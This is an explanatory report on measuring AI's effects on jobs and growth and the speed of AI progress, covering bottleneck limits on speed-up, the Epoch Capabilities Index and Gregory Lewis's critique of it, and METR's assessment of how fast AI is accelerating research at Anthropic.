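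To separate these explanations, researchers need to compare work that is similar except for the use of AI. For example, they could study companies where some customer service teams got a chatbot a year before others. Suppose employment falls by 8% in the teams with the chatbot and by 3% in the teams without it. A weak economy or moving jobs abroad would probably affect both groups, so the chatbot's effect is about five percentage points. The comparison works best if teams get the chatbot in a random order, or in one set by an accident of the software schedule. If managers start with the teams they already plan to cut, the estimate will be too high.

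Such a study could still miss effects outside the teams it covers. For example, a company with a good chatbot may win customers from a rival that then lays off staff. Researchers would also have to track total employment across countries, wages, and the number of young people hired. It would help to have separate figures for calls AI can handle, such as password resets, and calls it can't.

The studies that Ruan summarises differ on whether AI increases or reduces paid work. Albanesi and colleagues found that, before the current chatbots existed, European employment grew in occupations more exposed to AI, mostly skilled ones. Bonfiglioli and colleagues found that AI adoption reduced employment across local labour markets in the United States. Humlum and Vestergaard found that workers adopted chatbots rapidly, with little effect on earnings or recorded hours in the first years. These studies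 cover different places and periods, and mostly weaker AI than that of late 2026, so they don't rule out larger effects now.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments can adjust workforce policy in response to observed effects such as job losses. This is hard to do while the cause of the losses is disputed. The labour ministry with the retraining programme also can't wait for those effects to appear, so it has to act on tests and usage data, which are weaker evidence about jobs but are available sooner.

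### Growth when some work stays human

Replacing paid work on a large scale should eventually raise output, because the people and money it frees can produce something else. The effect may be small for a long time if some tasks still need people. Consider an architect who spends half her week drawing plans and the other half visiting sites and meeting clients. If AI makes the drawings instantly, she can take on at most twice as many projects, however good the drawings are, because the visits and meetings for each project still take as long as before.

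In general, if a share s of the work time becomes instant and the rest must still be done, speed rises by at most

1/(1 − s)

The same rule, known to programmers as Amdahl's law, limits how much faster a program runs when engineers speed up only part of it. If AI does the automated share s of a job k times as fast, rather than instantly, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − s + s/k). For example, if AI does half the job ten times as fast, the whole job gets done only 1.8 times as fast.

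The table also shows how much this would add to annual growth if it happened throughout the economy, spread evenly over ten years.

| Share of work time that becomes instant | Maximum speed-up | Extra growth per year for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 7% |
| 90% | 10 times | 26% |
| 95% | 20 times | 35% |
| 99% | 100 times | 58% |

Automating half of all work would be an enormous change for workers but would fall well short of the 20–30% growth that some definitions of transformative AI require. The last steps matter most, because going from 90% to 95% automation doubles the maximum speed, just as going from 0% to 50% does. A forecaster therefore can't predict growth from the share of tasks that AI can do without knowing what happens to the rest.

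The GDPval figures illustrate how checking AI's output can replace some of the human work that AI saves. If AI did every task perfectly but an expert still spent 109 minutes checking work that originally took 404, 27% of the working time would remain and the speed-up could never exceed 3.7 times. Checking could take less expert time if AI did it reliably. But the AI judge accepted nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's freelance projects as people did, which suggests that AI checking was still some way from reliable in mid-2026.

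The formula assumes the remaining work stays the same, and the bound fails when that work changes. Clients might accept a video tour instead of a site visit, or buy standard houses that need no meetings. More generally, people can switch to products that use a lot of cheap AI work and little human work. AI may also improve the quality of the result instead of speeding up the work, which a measure of speed misses. And if AI invents a better way of building, each remaining hour of human work will produce more. The bound is most reliable for a fixed product made in a fixed way, and least reliable over decades.

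Economists who expect slow growth think the human share will stay large for years. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total productivity by less than 0.7% over ten years. He multiplied the share of tasks AI could affect (about a fifth), the share of those that would be profitable to automate (about a quarter), and the cost savings on the automated tasks (around 14%). All three numbers are based on AI from 2023 or earlier, and better models could raise them, but his method is sound for estimating the value of automating a given set of tasks. It leaves out new products and faster science, which most people who expect rapid growth think will drive it.

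They argue that AI could take over the work of producing ideas, which raise output everywhere. If AI and robots could also do nearly every other task, the economy would no longer depend on the number of workers. It could spend part of its output on more chips and robots, which would produce still more, and growth would keep speeding up until energy, materials or something else ran short. Ruan describes work by Trammell and Korinek that derives conditions under which extensive automation changes the pattern of growth, and work by Davidson that finds that the conditions for explosive growth from automated AI research are demanding. Aghion, Jones and Jones show that much depends on how easily automated work can substitute for the tasks that remain. The two camps mostly disagree about how easy this substitution is and how soon the share of remaining tasks will shrink.

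Current growth figures can't settle whether AI is replacing paid work. Building data centres adds to GDP before any AI runs in them, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025. GDP also leaves out much of the value people get from free or cheap products. The same report estimates that generative AI gives American consumers $172 billion a year in value beyond what they pay. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue that a new technology can hold down measured productivity at first, because companies spend on training and reorganisation that national accounts don't count as investment.

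Wages may be a better guide to which camp is right. If the tasks that still need people are the bottleneck, employers will compete for people who can do them, so pay for those tasks should rise as AI makes other work cheaper. If AI is taking over those tasks too, output should grow while workers' share of income falls. That fall could have other causes, such as weaker unions, so to attribute it to AI, economists would need to see it first and most strongly in the occupations where AI has improved fastest.

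## Putting different tests on one scale

Epoch AI finds that AI benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, leaving later models little room to score higher. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, but 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, which imitates a contest for strong secondary-school students. By August 2025, GPT-5 was scoring 87% on OTIS Mock AIME. Measuring a trend from 2023 to 2026 therefore requires joining several tests together, although the first and last models may have no test in common.

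Time horizons avoid this problem, but somebody has to time people doing the tasks or estimate how long they would take. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) needs only the models' scores, which it combines across 41 benchmarks into one number for each model. Forecasters use it to compare models and to estimate how fast AI is improving, and the second use is much more controversial.

### How the index joins tests

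The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI assumes that

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ is the S-shaped curve from METR's time-horizon formula. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

The slope determines how quickly a benchmark's scores rise with capability. WeirdML, which tests machine learning code, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, are about equally difficult on this scale. But a model has to gain about 35 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and only 13 on ARC-AGI. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a test whose questions are all about equally hard is very sensitive to small differences between models near that level, but nearly useless for comparing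 other models.

Two models that never took the same test can be compared through a third that took both of their tests. Suppose these were the only scores anyone had:

| | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (September 2023) | 54% | – |
| GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | 91% | 7% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | – | 87% |

The formula ln(p/(1 − p)) turns a score p back into α(C − D). On GSM8K, this gives 0.16 for Mistral 7B and 2.31 for GPT-4o mini, a difference of 2.15. D is the same for both models, so it cancels out, and dividing by the slope α gives the gap in capability. With a slope of 0.15, GPT-4o mini is about 14 points ahead.

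On OTIS Mock AIME, GPT-4o mini comes out at −2.59 and GPT-5 at 1.90, a difference of 4.49. With a slope of 0.19, that puts GPT-5 about 24 points ahead of GPT-4o mini, and so 38 points ahead of Mistral 7B. The same numbers give predicted scores of 99.7% for GPT-5 on GSM8K and 0.5% for Mistral 7B on OTIS Mock AIME. Giving both models just one of these tests would have shown which was better, but would have revealed little about the size of the gap.

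This example derives its two slopes from Epoch AI's published capability scores for the three models, which were 112, 126 and 150. Epoch AI estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together, choosing the values that best fit all the test scores. The slopes strongly affect the gaps between models. If OTIS Mock AIME had a slope of 0.15 instead of 0.19, GPT-5's lead over GPT-4o mini would be 30 points instead of 24.

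The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Doubling every C and D and halving every slope would leave the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but this doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. On the scale in the paper that introduced the method, GPT-5 is at 2.65.

### Evidence that the ranking is sound

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted the original version to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the scores they would have had from testing every model on every benchmark. They acknowledge that no single number can fully describe a model's abilities, and say they chose the simplest method to see whether it would be informative.

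The single number accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. For the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data, the median share was 62%. The method makes no assumption about release dates, but the capability of the best models still rose in a roughly straight line over time.

Other rankings mostly agree with the index. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared it with a measure built from a different set of benchmarks and found a rank correlation of 0.97 across 118 model versions, where 1 would mean the same order. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI's abilities, found that its main results kept the same direction when it replaced the index with either of two other scales.

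The order is less certain when two models are close or have different strengths. In September 2026, Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. An index with more software tests might have put Fable 5.1 first overall.

These separate scores for software and mathematics can't show in which field AI is improving faster, because the method rescales both to match the general index, according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*. Adding people to the scale causes another problem, because some tests are trivial for people and hard for AI. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore tries giving each test-taker four abilities instead of one.

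### Lewis's argument about speed

Epoch AI says its index has a linear scale, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, and a steeper trend means faster progress. Gregory Lewis (2026) disputes this in *General capability*, an essay he wrote as a contractor for the research organisation Forethought. He thinks no existing measure can show how fast AI capability in general is growing.

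He starts with what a claim about the speed of progress requires. Saying that AI improved twice as much this year as last year compares two differences. That comparison makes sense only on an interval scale, where equal differences in number stand for equal differences in the thing measured. Celsius is an interval scale because going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 30. Saying that one model is "twice as capable" as another also requires a true zero, which Celsius doesn't have.

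Test scores don't meet this requirement, because they give only an order. If one student gets six questions right out of ten and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths, but nobody would say 50% better. The scores are evidence of how well each student answers questions like these, which is only a rough guide to their mathematical ability. How rough depends on the test's construct validity, which is how well it measures what people take it to measure. A rough guide is enough to rank the students, but not to measure how far apart they are. With AI, the same gain in score can matter enormously or hardly at all. An autopilot may be useless until it is right 99.99% of the time, while an AI that makes a scientific breakthrough in 1% of its attempts could already change the world.

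The index turns scores into evenly spaced points, but this doesn't solve the problem because, as Lewis points out, the spacing comes from the assumed curve. On Epoch AI's curve, going from 50% to 73% on a test counts as the same gain in capability as going from 73% to 88%. On a straight line, the second gain would be two thirds of the first. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line with flat ends, and it fitted the data about as well. IQ scores have the same weakness. Traditional IQ tests rank people and then fit the ranks to a bell curve, so the gap between 85 and 100 equals the gap between 115 and 130 by convention.

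Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem, since another reasonable curve would change small gaps between models but not the overall picture. He is more concerned that the index assumes every benchmark has the same shape of curve, only shifted and stretched. If each benchmark can have its own shape, the scores determine only the order of the models.

GPT-4 scores 126 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-5 scores 150. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The first 24-point gain took 29 months and the second took 15, so progress seems to have almost doubled in speed. But if a point above 150 represented half as much capability as a point below 150, the speed would hardly have changed.

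Finally, people design benchmarks around the models they want to compare, so the tests change as the models do. Suppose AI had always improved by two units a year at reasoning and one unit a year at everything else. An index that relied on general knowledge tests until 2024 and reasoning tests afterwards could show the rate of progress doubling, although nothing had sped up. Lewis concludes that an apparent acceleration may come from the change in tests.

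### A straight line or an exponential

In Lewis's first main example, the same progress looks steady on one chart and explosive on another. The best scores on the index have risen roughly in a straight line since September 2024, by about 14 points a year, while time horizons have grown exponentially. When the index was launched, a gain of five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon, so readers can roughly convert either chart into the other.

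| | ECI | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 126 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150 | 293 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155 | 719 minutes |

On the index, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is about a fifth as large as the step from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, but in minutes it is larger than the distance from zero to Opus 4.5. If minutes were a linear measure of capability, this one upgrade, which came less than three months after Opus 4.5, would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

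Lewis admits that this example is a little unfair. Opus 4.6 was above the trend, its horizon was very uncertain, and on the 80% horizon the increase was only 40% as large as all the growth before it. But any steady exponential gives a similar result. If a quantity doubles every six months, it always grows more in the latest seven months than in all the time before.

He suggests that the horizon grows exponentially because the time a person needs seems to grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them. An adult remembers the answer to 7 × 8 at once, while a child may have to work it out. The same adult might need weeks with a textbook to solve an exam problem that a doctoral student in mathematics can do quickly, but few people would say the student is thousands of times better at mathematics. On METR's tasks, each additional 6% of the total score corresponds to about one doubling of the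 horizon. AI could therefore improve steadily at completing tasks while its horizon, measured in human time, grew exponentially.

The time horizon is still a valid measure. An employer pays for hours, and a model that can do jobs twice as long may be much more useful. But it's a mistake to treat the number of hours as the amount of capability. Lewis accepts that neither reading is mathematically wrong, and that human time may be the better measure for some purposes.

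### The speed-up in 2024

Lewis's other main example is a change that Epoch AI had presented as evidence of faster progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster that October. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* found that the rate of increase on the index rose from about 8 to about 15 points a year.

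Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) then checked the result on four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, a separate index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML. The researchers fitted eight kinds of trend to the earlier results on each measure and compared how well they predicted later ones. On the first three measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and for other models predicted best. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep as the other. The researchers found no acceleration on WeirdML.

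Lewis offers another explanation for the index. Reasoning models appeared in 2024, but so did many new benchmarks, mostly for maths, coding and multi-step problems, which are what reasoning models do best. Adding such tests could tilt the index towards the new models' strengths and exaggerate their general improvement. He found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as those of older ones, as he would expect if this had happened.

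He sees a similar join between easy and longer tasks in METR's collection. The speed-up comes at about the point where models finish the easiest quarter of the tasks, which are single steps, and move on to the longer HCAST tasks. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task 36% of the time. At 98% per step, it completes the task 67% of the time. A model that improves steadily at single steps could therefore seem to improve faster when testers start giving it longer tasks.

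If he is right about both joins, the index and the time horizon don't confirm each other, because both changed from easier tests to ones that suit reasoning models. His explanation also roughly fits Epoch AI's other checks. WeirdML, a single benchmark with no join between old and new tests, showed no speed-up. In the mathematics index, the only benchmark from before 2024 had a slope 30–40% lower than the others, and Lewis thinks the speed-up there looks smaller than on the main index.

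Epoch AI explains WeirdML differently. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and companies haven't focused their training on such conditions. Also, only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, which makes a change in the speed of progress hard to detect.

Lewis calls his evidence "far from conclusive". New benchmarks may really separate models more sharply, in which case the index may have corrected for this properly. Older benchmarks may also seem less sharp because most models in the data score near the top of them. He didn't recalculate the index using only older or only newer benchmarks, because a real speed-up might not be visible with even less data.

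Results on one unchanged test give Epoch AI some support. In its data, the best score on OTIS Mock AIME rose from 1% in March 2023 to 10% in July 2024, then jumped to 73% by December, when OpenAI released its reasoning model o1. A change of tests can't explain that jump. But how large it is compared with earlier progress depends on how much the rise from 1% to 10% should count, and reasoning models should do particularly well on a maths contest.

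There is therefore good evidence that contest maths improved suddenly when reasoning models arrived, but much weaker evidence that AI progress in general nearly doubled in speed. Epoch AI warns that the three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically. The dates also don't match perfectly, because Epoch AI's first analysis put the change on the index in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out.

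### Replies to Lewis

A commenter on the essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* wrote that "basically everyone who works on the metrics" agrees with Lewis. That is hard to reconcile with even Epoch AI's qualified statement that its scale is linear "in theory". Lewis considers economic measures the least bad, but the same commenter joked that extrapolating Anthropic's revenue would make it equal to the rest of the world's output in about three years. Dollars have a true zero and equal steps, but a trend measured in them isn't necessarily safe to extrapolate.

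Another commenter questioned whether even temperature has a natural scale. Cooling something by one degree is far harder near absolute zero than at room temperature, so the most useful spacing may depend on the purpose. Engineers deal with this by choosing the outcome they care about and checking whether their measurements predict it. Lewis also discusses the history of thermometers. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, but scientists gradually improved their instruments and theories together. AI measures differ in much more basic ways, such as whether they show progress as linear or exponential.

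The engineers' approach suggests that the index's spacing is useful if it helps to predict results that nobody has seen yet. In September 2026 Epoch AI extended its straight line for reasoning models to mid-November, which gave a score of about 168, with a 90% range of 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 scored 174, at the top of that range. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Epoch AI changed its calculation in between, as *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes. Many successful predictions would show that the index is a good forecasting tool, but not that each point stands for the same amount of capability.

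### Claims that need only an order

When the index gives only an order, we can still make a claim about capability if it stays true no matter how we stretch or squeeze parts of the scale.

| Claim | Survives? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is more capable overall than GPT-4 | Yes | It depends only on the order |
| GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 was a bigger step than Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | Yes | The smaller step is part of the larger one |
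| GPT-5 to Fable 5.2 was as big a step as GPT-4 to GPT-5 | No | It compares two separate gaps |
| AI progress doubled in speed in 2024 | No | It compares gains at different levels of capability |
| The best open-weight model is six months behind | Yes | It compares the dates when models reached the same level |
| The time horizon on METR's tasks doubled in four months | Yes, as a claim about human working time | Minutes are evenly spaced, whatever they show about capability |

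Lags are especially useful because they measure the gap between models in time rather than in points on a capability scale. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, the open-weight model with the highest score on Epoch's cybersecurity index, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Stretching the index's scale would change the scores but not the lag. The lag could still be wrong if the tests ranked the models incorrectly.

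Lewis thinks people can sometimes also rank the gaps themselves. Most people would agree that the United States is much closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is, although no unit of democracy exists. Likewise, it is reasonable to say that AI improved more between GPT-4 and Fable 5.2 than between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which came out three months apart. People can compare very unequal gaps this way, but they can't distinguish a speed-up of 1.8 times from one of 2.2.

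Some safety commitments depend on that finer distinction. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is AI capabilities improving at twice the baseline pace, and METR's November assessment of the company used a trend on Anthropic's own version of the index, according to Globaia. If the spacing of the points depends partly on an assumed curve, then whether progress appears to have doubled in speed also depends partly on that curve. A threshold based on particular tasks that AI can complete would avoid this problem, though someone would still have to decide which tasks matter.

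## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

Faster AI progress matters most if AI itself is causing it, because better models would then speed up the work on their successors, which could speed up the next round even more. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated AI research achieves in months what would take many years at the current rate. Many forecasters therefore watch research acceleration, the factor by which AI systems speed up AI progress, more closely than any other effect. It also affects their other forecasts. If the rate of progress doubles, a predicted date for automated office work based on the past rate will be too late.

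### Four numbers for one company

People use at least four different quantities to show that AI is speeding up AI research. These are the figures for Anthropic between August and October 2026:

| Quantity | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code that AI writes | Over 90% | Anthropic's count for September |
| Share of research and development that AI leads | 26% | Anthropic's estimate for August, partly from Claude's own ratings |
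| Time AI saves a researcher | Work goes about 12 times as fast | Informal polls of staff in October |
| Speed of progress as a whole | About twice the earlier rate | METR's assessment |

Anthropic reported the figure for code in a securities filing in October. Such a number can be very high while the speed of progress barely changes. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and used to spend 8 of them writing code. AI now writes 90% of the lines, but the researcher still has to explain what the code should do, read it and fix it, so coding still takes 5 hours. The work that used to take 40 hours now takes 37, which makes the researcher 1.08 times as fast.

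Research also needs computing power for experiments, and AI hasn't supplied any more of that. Kwa (2026) cites a suggestion by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that the speed of research is roughly

(speed of researchers)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

If researchers work 1.08 times as fast with the same computing power, research speeds up by about 4%. Progress also comes from training each new model with more computing power, and this part continues as before. If better methods account for half of all progress, the overall rate rises by about 2%. AI leads none of the research in this example, because the researcher still chooses every experiment.

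If AI writes 90% of a researcher's code, the researcher's work could speed up a lot, provided that coding used to fill most of the week and the researcher can check the AI's code in minutes. The share of code written by AI isn't enough on its own to determine how large the gain is.

### Code written and research led

The share of code written by AI also becomes less informative as it approaches 100%. Kwa thinks AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code by late 2025, when its staff were producing 2.5 times as much code per person as before AI. Output per person then more than tripled by the second quarter of 2026, when the typical engineer was merging 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warned that this figure "is almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

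The share of research that Claude leads is closer to what forecasters want to know. If that 26% took no human time and the other work went on as before, research would be 1/(1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast, according to the bottleneck formula. The real gain could be smaller, because people supervise the tasks that Claude leads, or larger, because Claude also helps with tasks that people lead. The estimate weights tasks by human working time, so a month of routine data cleaning counts for more than an afternoon spent on the idea behind the next model.

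### A trial that METR could no longer run

An experiment is the most direct way to find out how much time AI saves. In early 2025, METR asked experienced software developers to list tasks from their own open-source projects, then decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

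That result is now out of date, since the slowdown was measured in people who were often new to AI tools and used models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The difference between the speedup they felt and the slowdown METR measured is still a useful warning, because much of the evidence about newer models comes from asking people how much faster they think AI makes them.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the results in February 2026, from more than 800 tasks:

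| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| From the first trial | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| New to the trial | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

METR thinks these results probably understate the benefit of AI, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without it. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One developer admitted avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to give up AI.

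A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if developers leave out a few tasks. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 5 hours each by hand and 4.5 hours with AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand and 2 hours with AI. AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 40, a saving of 50%. If the developer leaves the two long tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%.

Time per task was also becoming hard to measure. Some developers had several AI agents running at once, or worked on something else while an agent finished. For others, the quality of the code or the amount of documentation differed between tasks done with and without AI. Some were less likely to complete tasks they had to do without AI, and one completed none of those.

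METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, and trials in which each person uses AI for all of their tasks or for none. The second design would stop people from choosing which tasks to submit, but those who depend most on AI would be even less likely to sign up. METR's *Notes* lists other approaches, including an analysis of 5,305 transcripts of METR staff using a coding agent, and a search of public records in mathematics, algorithms and computer security for signs of faster discovery.

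### What people say about their own speed

Surveys are much easier to run, but their results depend on whether they ask about speed or value. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI tools, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR had expected this difference. Someone who writes three programs in the time one used to take hasn't tripled their useful output if nobody needed the other two. Kwa gives an example from METR, where people used AI to chart the dependencies between all the tasks in a project, which they wouldn't have bothered to do by hand.

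Anthropic's staff reported a median fourfold increase in output in March 2026. On one demanding interpretation, described in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, this means Anthropic would do equally well without AI if its technical staff worked four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking. The article calls a gain of that size very unlikely. Another outside estimate from early 2026, in *My picture of the present in AI*, was that AI sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of about 1.6, but it predates the announcement of the Claude Mythos models.

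Anthropic had used an earlier staff survey as evidence that risk from automated research was low. METR (2026) objected that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, the wording of its questions and the difficulty people have in estimating such effects accurately. The 12-fold figure from October has similar weaknesses, so it is poor evidence that researchers do a year's work in a month, though it is good evidence that they find the newest models much more useful than earlier ones.

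### Converting code into progress

Kwa tries to connect the different measures with a formula. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time on coding, and AI has multiplied the amount of code by M, then

speed-up of researchers = M^β

Kwa assumes that the exponent β was about 0.5, so 8 times as much code makes researchers 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times as fast. By Greenblatt's formula, research as a whole then becomes 2.8^0.55 ≈ 1.8 times as fast. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

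The figure of 2.8 can exceed the bottleneck formula's limit, which is a doubling when half of the work becomes instant, because that limit applies only if the work stays the same. Kwa lets researchers switch to projects that need more code, such as testing ten versions of an idea instead of two. If coding and the rest of research had to stay in fixed proportions, the amount of code couldn't have risen more than twofold either. It rose eightfold, so researchers must have changed how they work or begun to write code that is worth less.

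Kwa also considers the second possibility. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines of code when they could use AI. If AI-written code is 1.83 times as long for the same purpose, the real increase in output is about 4.4-fold, and the two formulas give a speed-up of 2.1 times for researchers and 1.5 times for research. AI may also help less with the code that matters most. Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents alone made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as fast.

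Cotra works in the opposite direction, from a doubling of overall progress to the help that researchers must be getting. Her calculation has three steps:

1. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power for training. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast to double the whole.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power is unchanged, researchers have to be 4 to 9 times as fast, the square of the first range.
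3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, she guesses, it has to be about tenfold.

Kwa estimates that making researchers only 3.5 times as fast would double the pace of research. Much of the difference from Cotra's estimate comes from her first step, which Kwa leaves out. If methods have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, his version of the formula requires researchers to be 5 to 7 times as fast.

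Cotra points out that her tenfold figure is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported. But she calls her figure very uncertain, and the staff's estimates are informal, so the match could easily be a coincidence. Someone who knows only one of the four quantities can't calculate the others with any precision.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to measure overall speed directly, using Anthropic's internal data. Its staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, and that METR held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

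Anthropic could turn down individual requests for information. According to Brinsa, METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. It did see their benchmark scores and learn when most employees gained access to each one, so it could place them on the same timeline as the public models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A true figure of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise METR. The main evidence that it could publish is a trend on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

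| Calculation | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would make the later improvement look too large. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation, which makes recent progress harder to measure. Every ratio in the table depends on the assumption that a point on the index represents the same amount of progress at any level, which Lewis disputes.

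*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as a cause of the acceleration. METR thinks factors unrelated to AI probably contributed in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the overall pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, research acceleration is about 1.8. It would be about 1.24 with METR's lower figure of 1.3 for the overall pace, and 2.6 with the upper figure of 3.

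Outsiders can see only part of the reasoning behind the 80%. Ruling out training compute leaves other explanations, such as more researchers or better training data. Cotra writes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing that AI is sustaining the faster pace of progress. LessWrong user dprkay adds in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) that two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one called it the biggest factor. Another researcher's preferred explanation is redacted and appears only as a "non-AI factor".

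Anthropic redacted evidence including key intermediate measurements, estimates of how quickly methods were improving, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. METR found nothing that would obviously stop progress from accelerating further, but readers can't check the analysis behind that finding. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence "had multiple plausible interpretations", so even the full version might not have settled the matter.

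The public therefore has to rely heavily on METR's judgement. METR disclosed two reasons for caution about that judgement. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic before or during the work and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their contributions. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Partway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' capabilities.

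Despite these limits, the assessment is much better evidence of overall speed than staff surveys or counts of code. METR saw results from models that outsiders couldn't test, and it was willing to say that Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration.

According to METR, AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this could change soon.

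### A faster trend or a single jump

The index could also have risen faster because of one unusually good family of models. Suppose it normally gains 15 points a year, and a new, larger kind of model adds a one-time 5 points. The index gains 20 points that year, a third more than usual, but only 15 the next. A forecaster who mistook the jump for a faster trend would expect too much progress afterwards.

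Mowshowitz accepts that the data from Anthropic's public models alone could fit a jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress at the old rate. He argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out. Including them raised the estimated speed-up from Anthropic's earlier published figure of roughly 1.7 to 1.9.

dprkay used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw METR's chart and found that a combination fits well. In this version the index jumps with Mythos and then climbs 1.63 times as fast as before. If the faster climb starts ten weeks after Anthropic had an early version of Mythos Preview, to allow time for the model to affect research, the figure is 1.69. dprkay's best guess is that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached double only recently.

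METR's finding about training compute fits poorly with this explanation, because a larger model normally takes more compute to train, so a jump in size should show up as faster growth in compute. dprkay suggests that Mythos may have been on the normal trend while the smaller Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were below it. Outsiders can't check this without Anthropic's figures for each model. dprkay concedes that the pattern may be noise, since the chart contains few models and the uncertainty about each is large.

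Both versions show real acceleration, and 1.63 is inside METR's confidence interval. The choice between them matters more for forecasting future progress, because a jump from a larger model doesn't repeat unless the company can afford to increase the size again.

### Leaving AI to make a discovery

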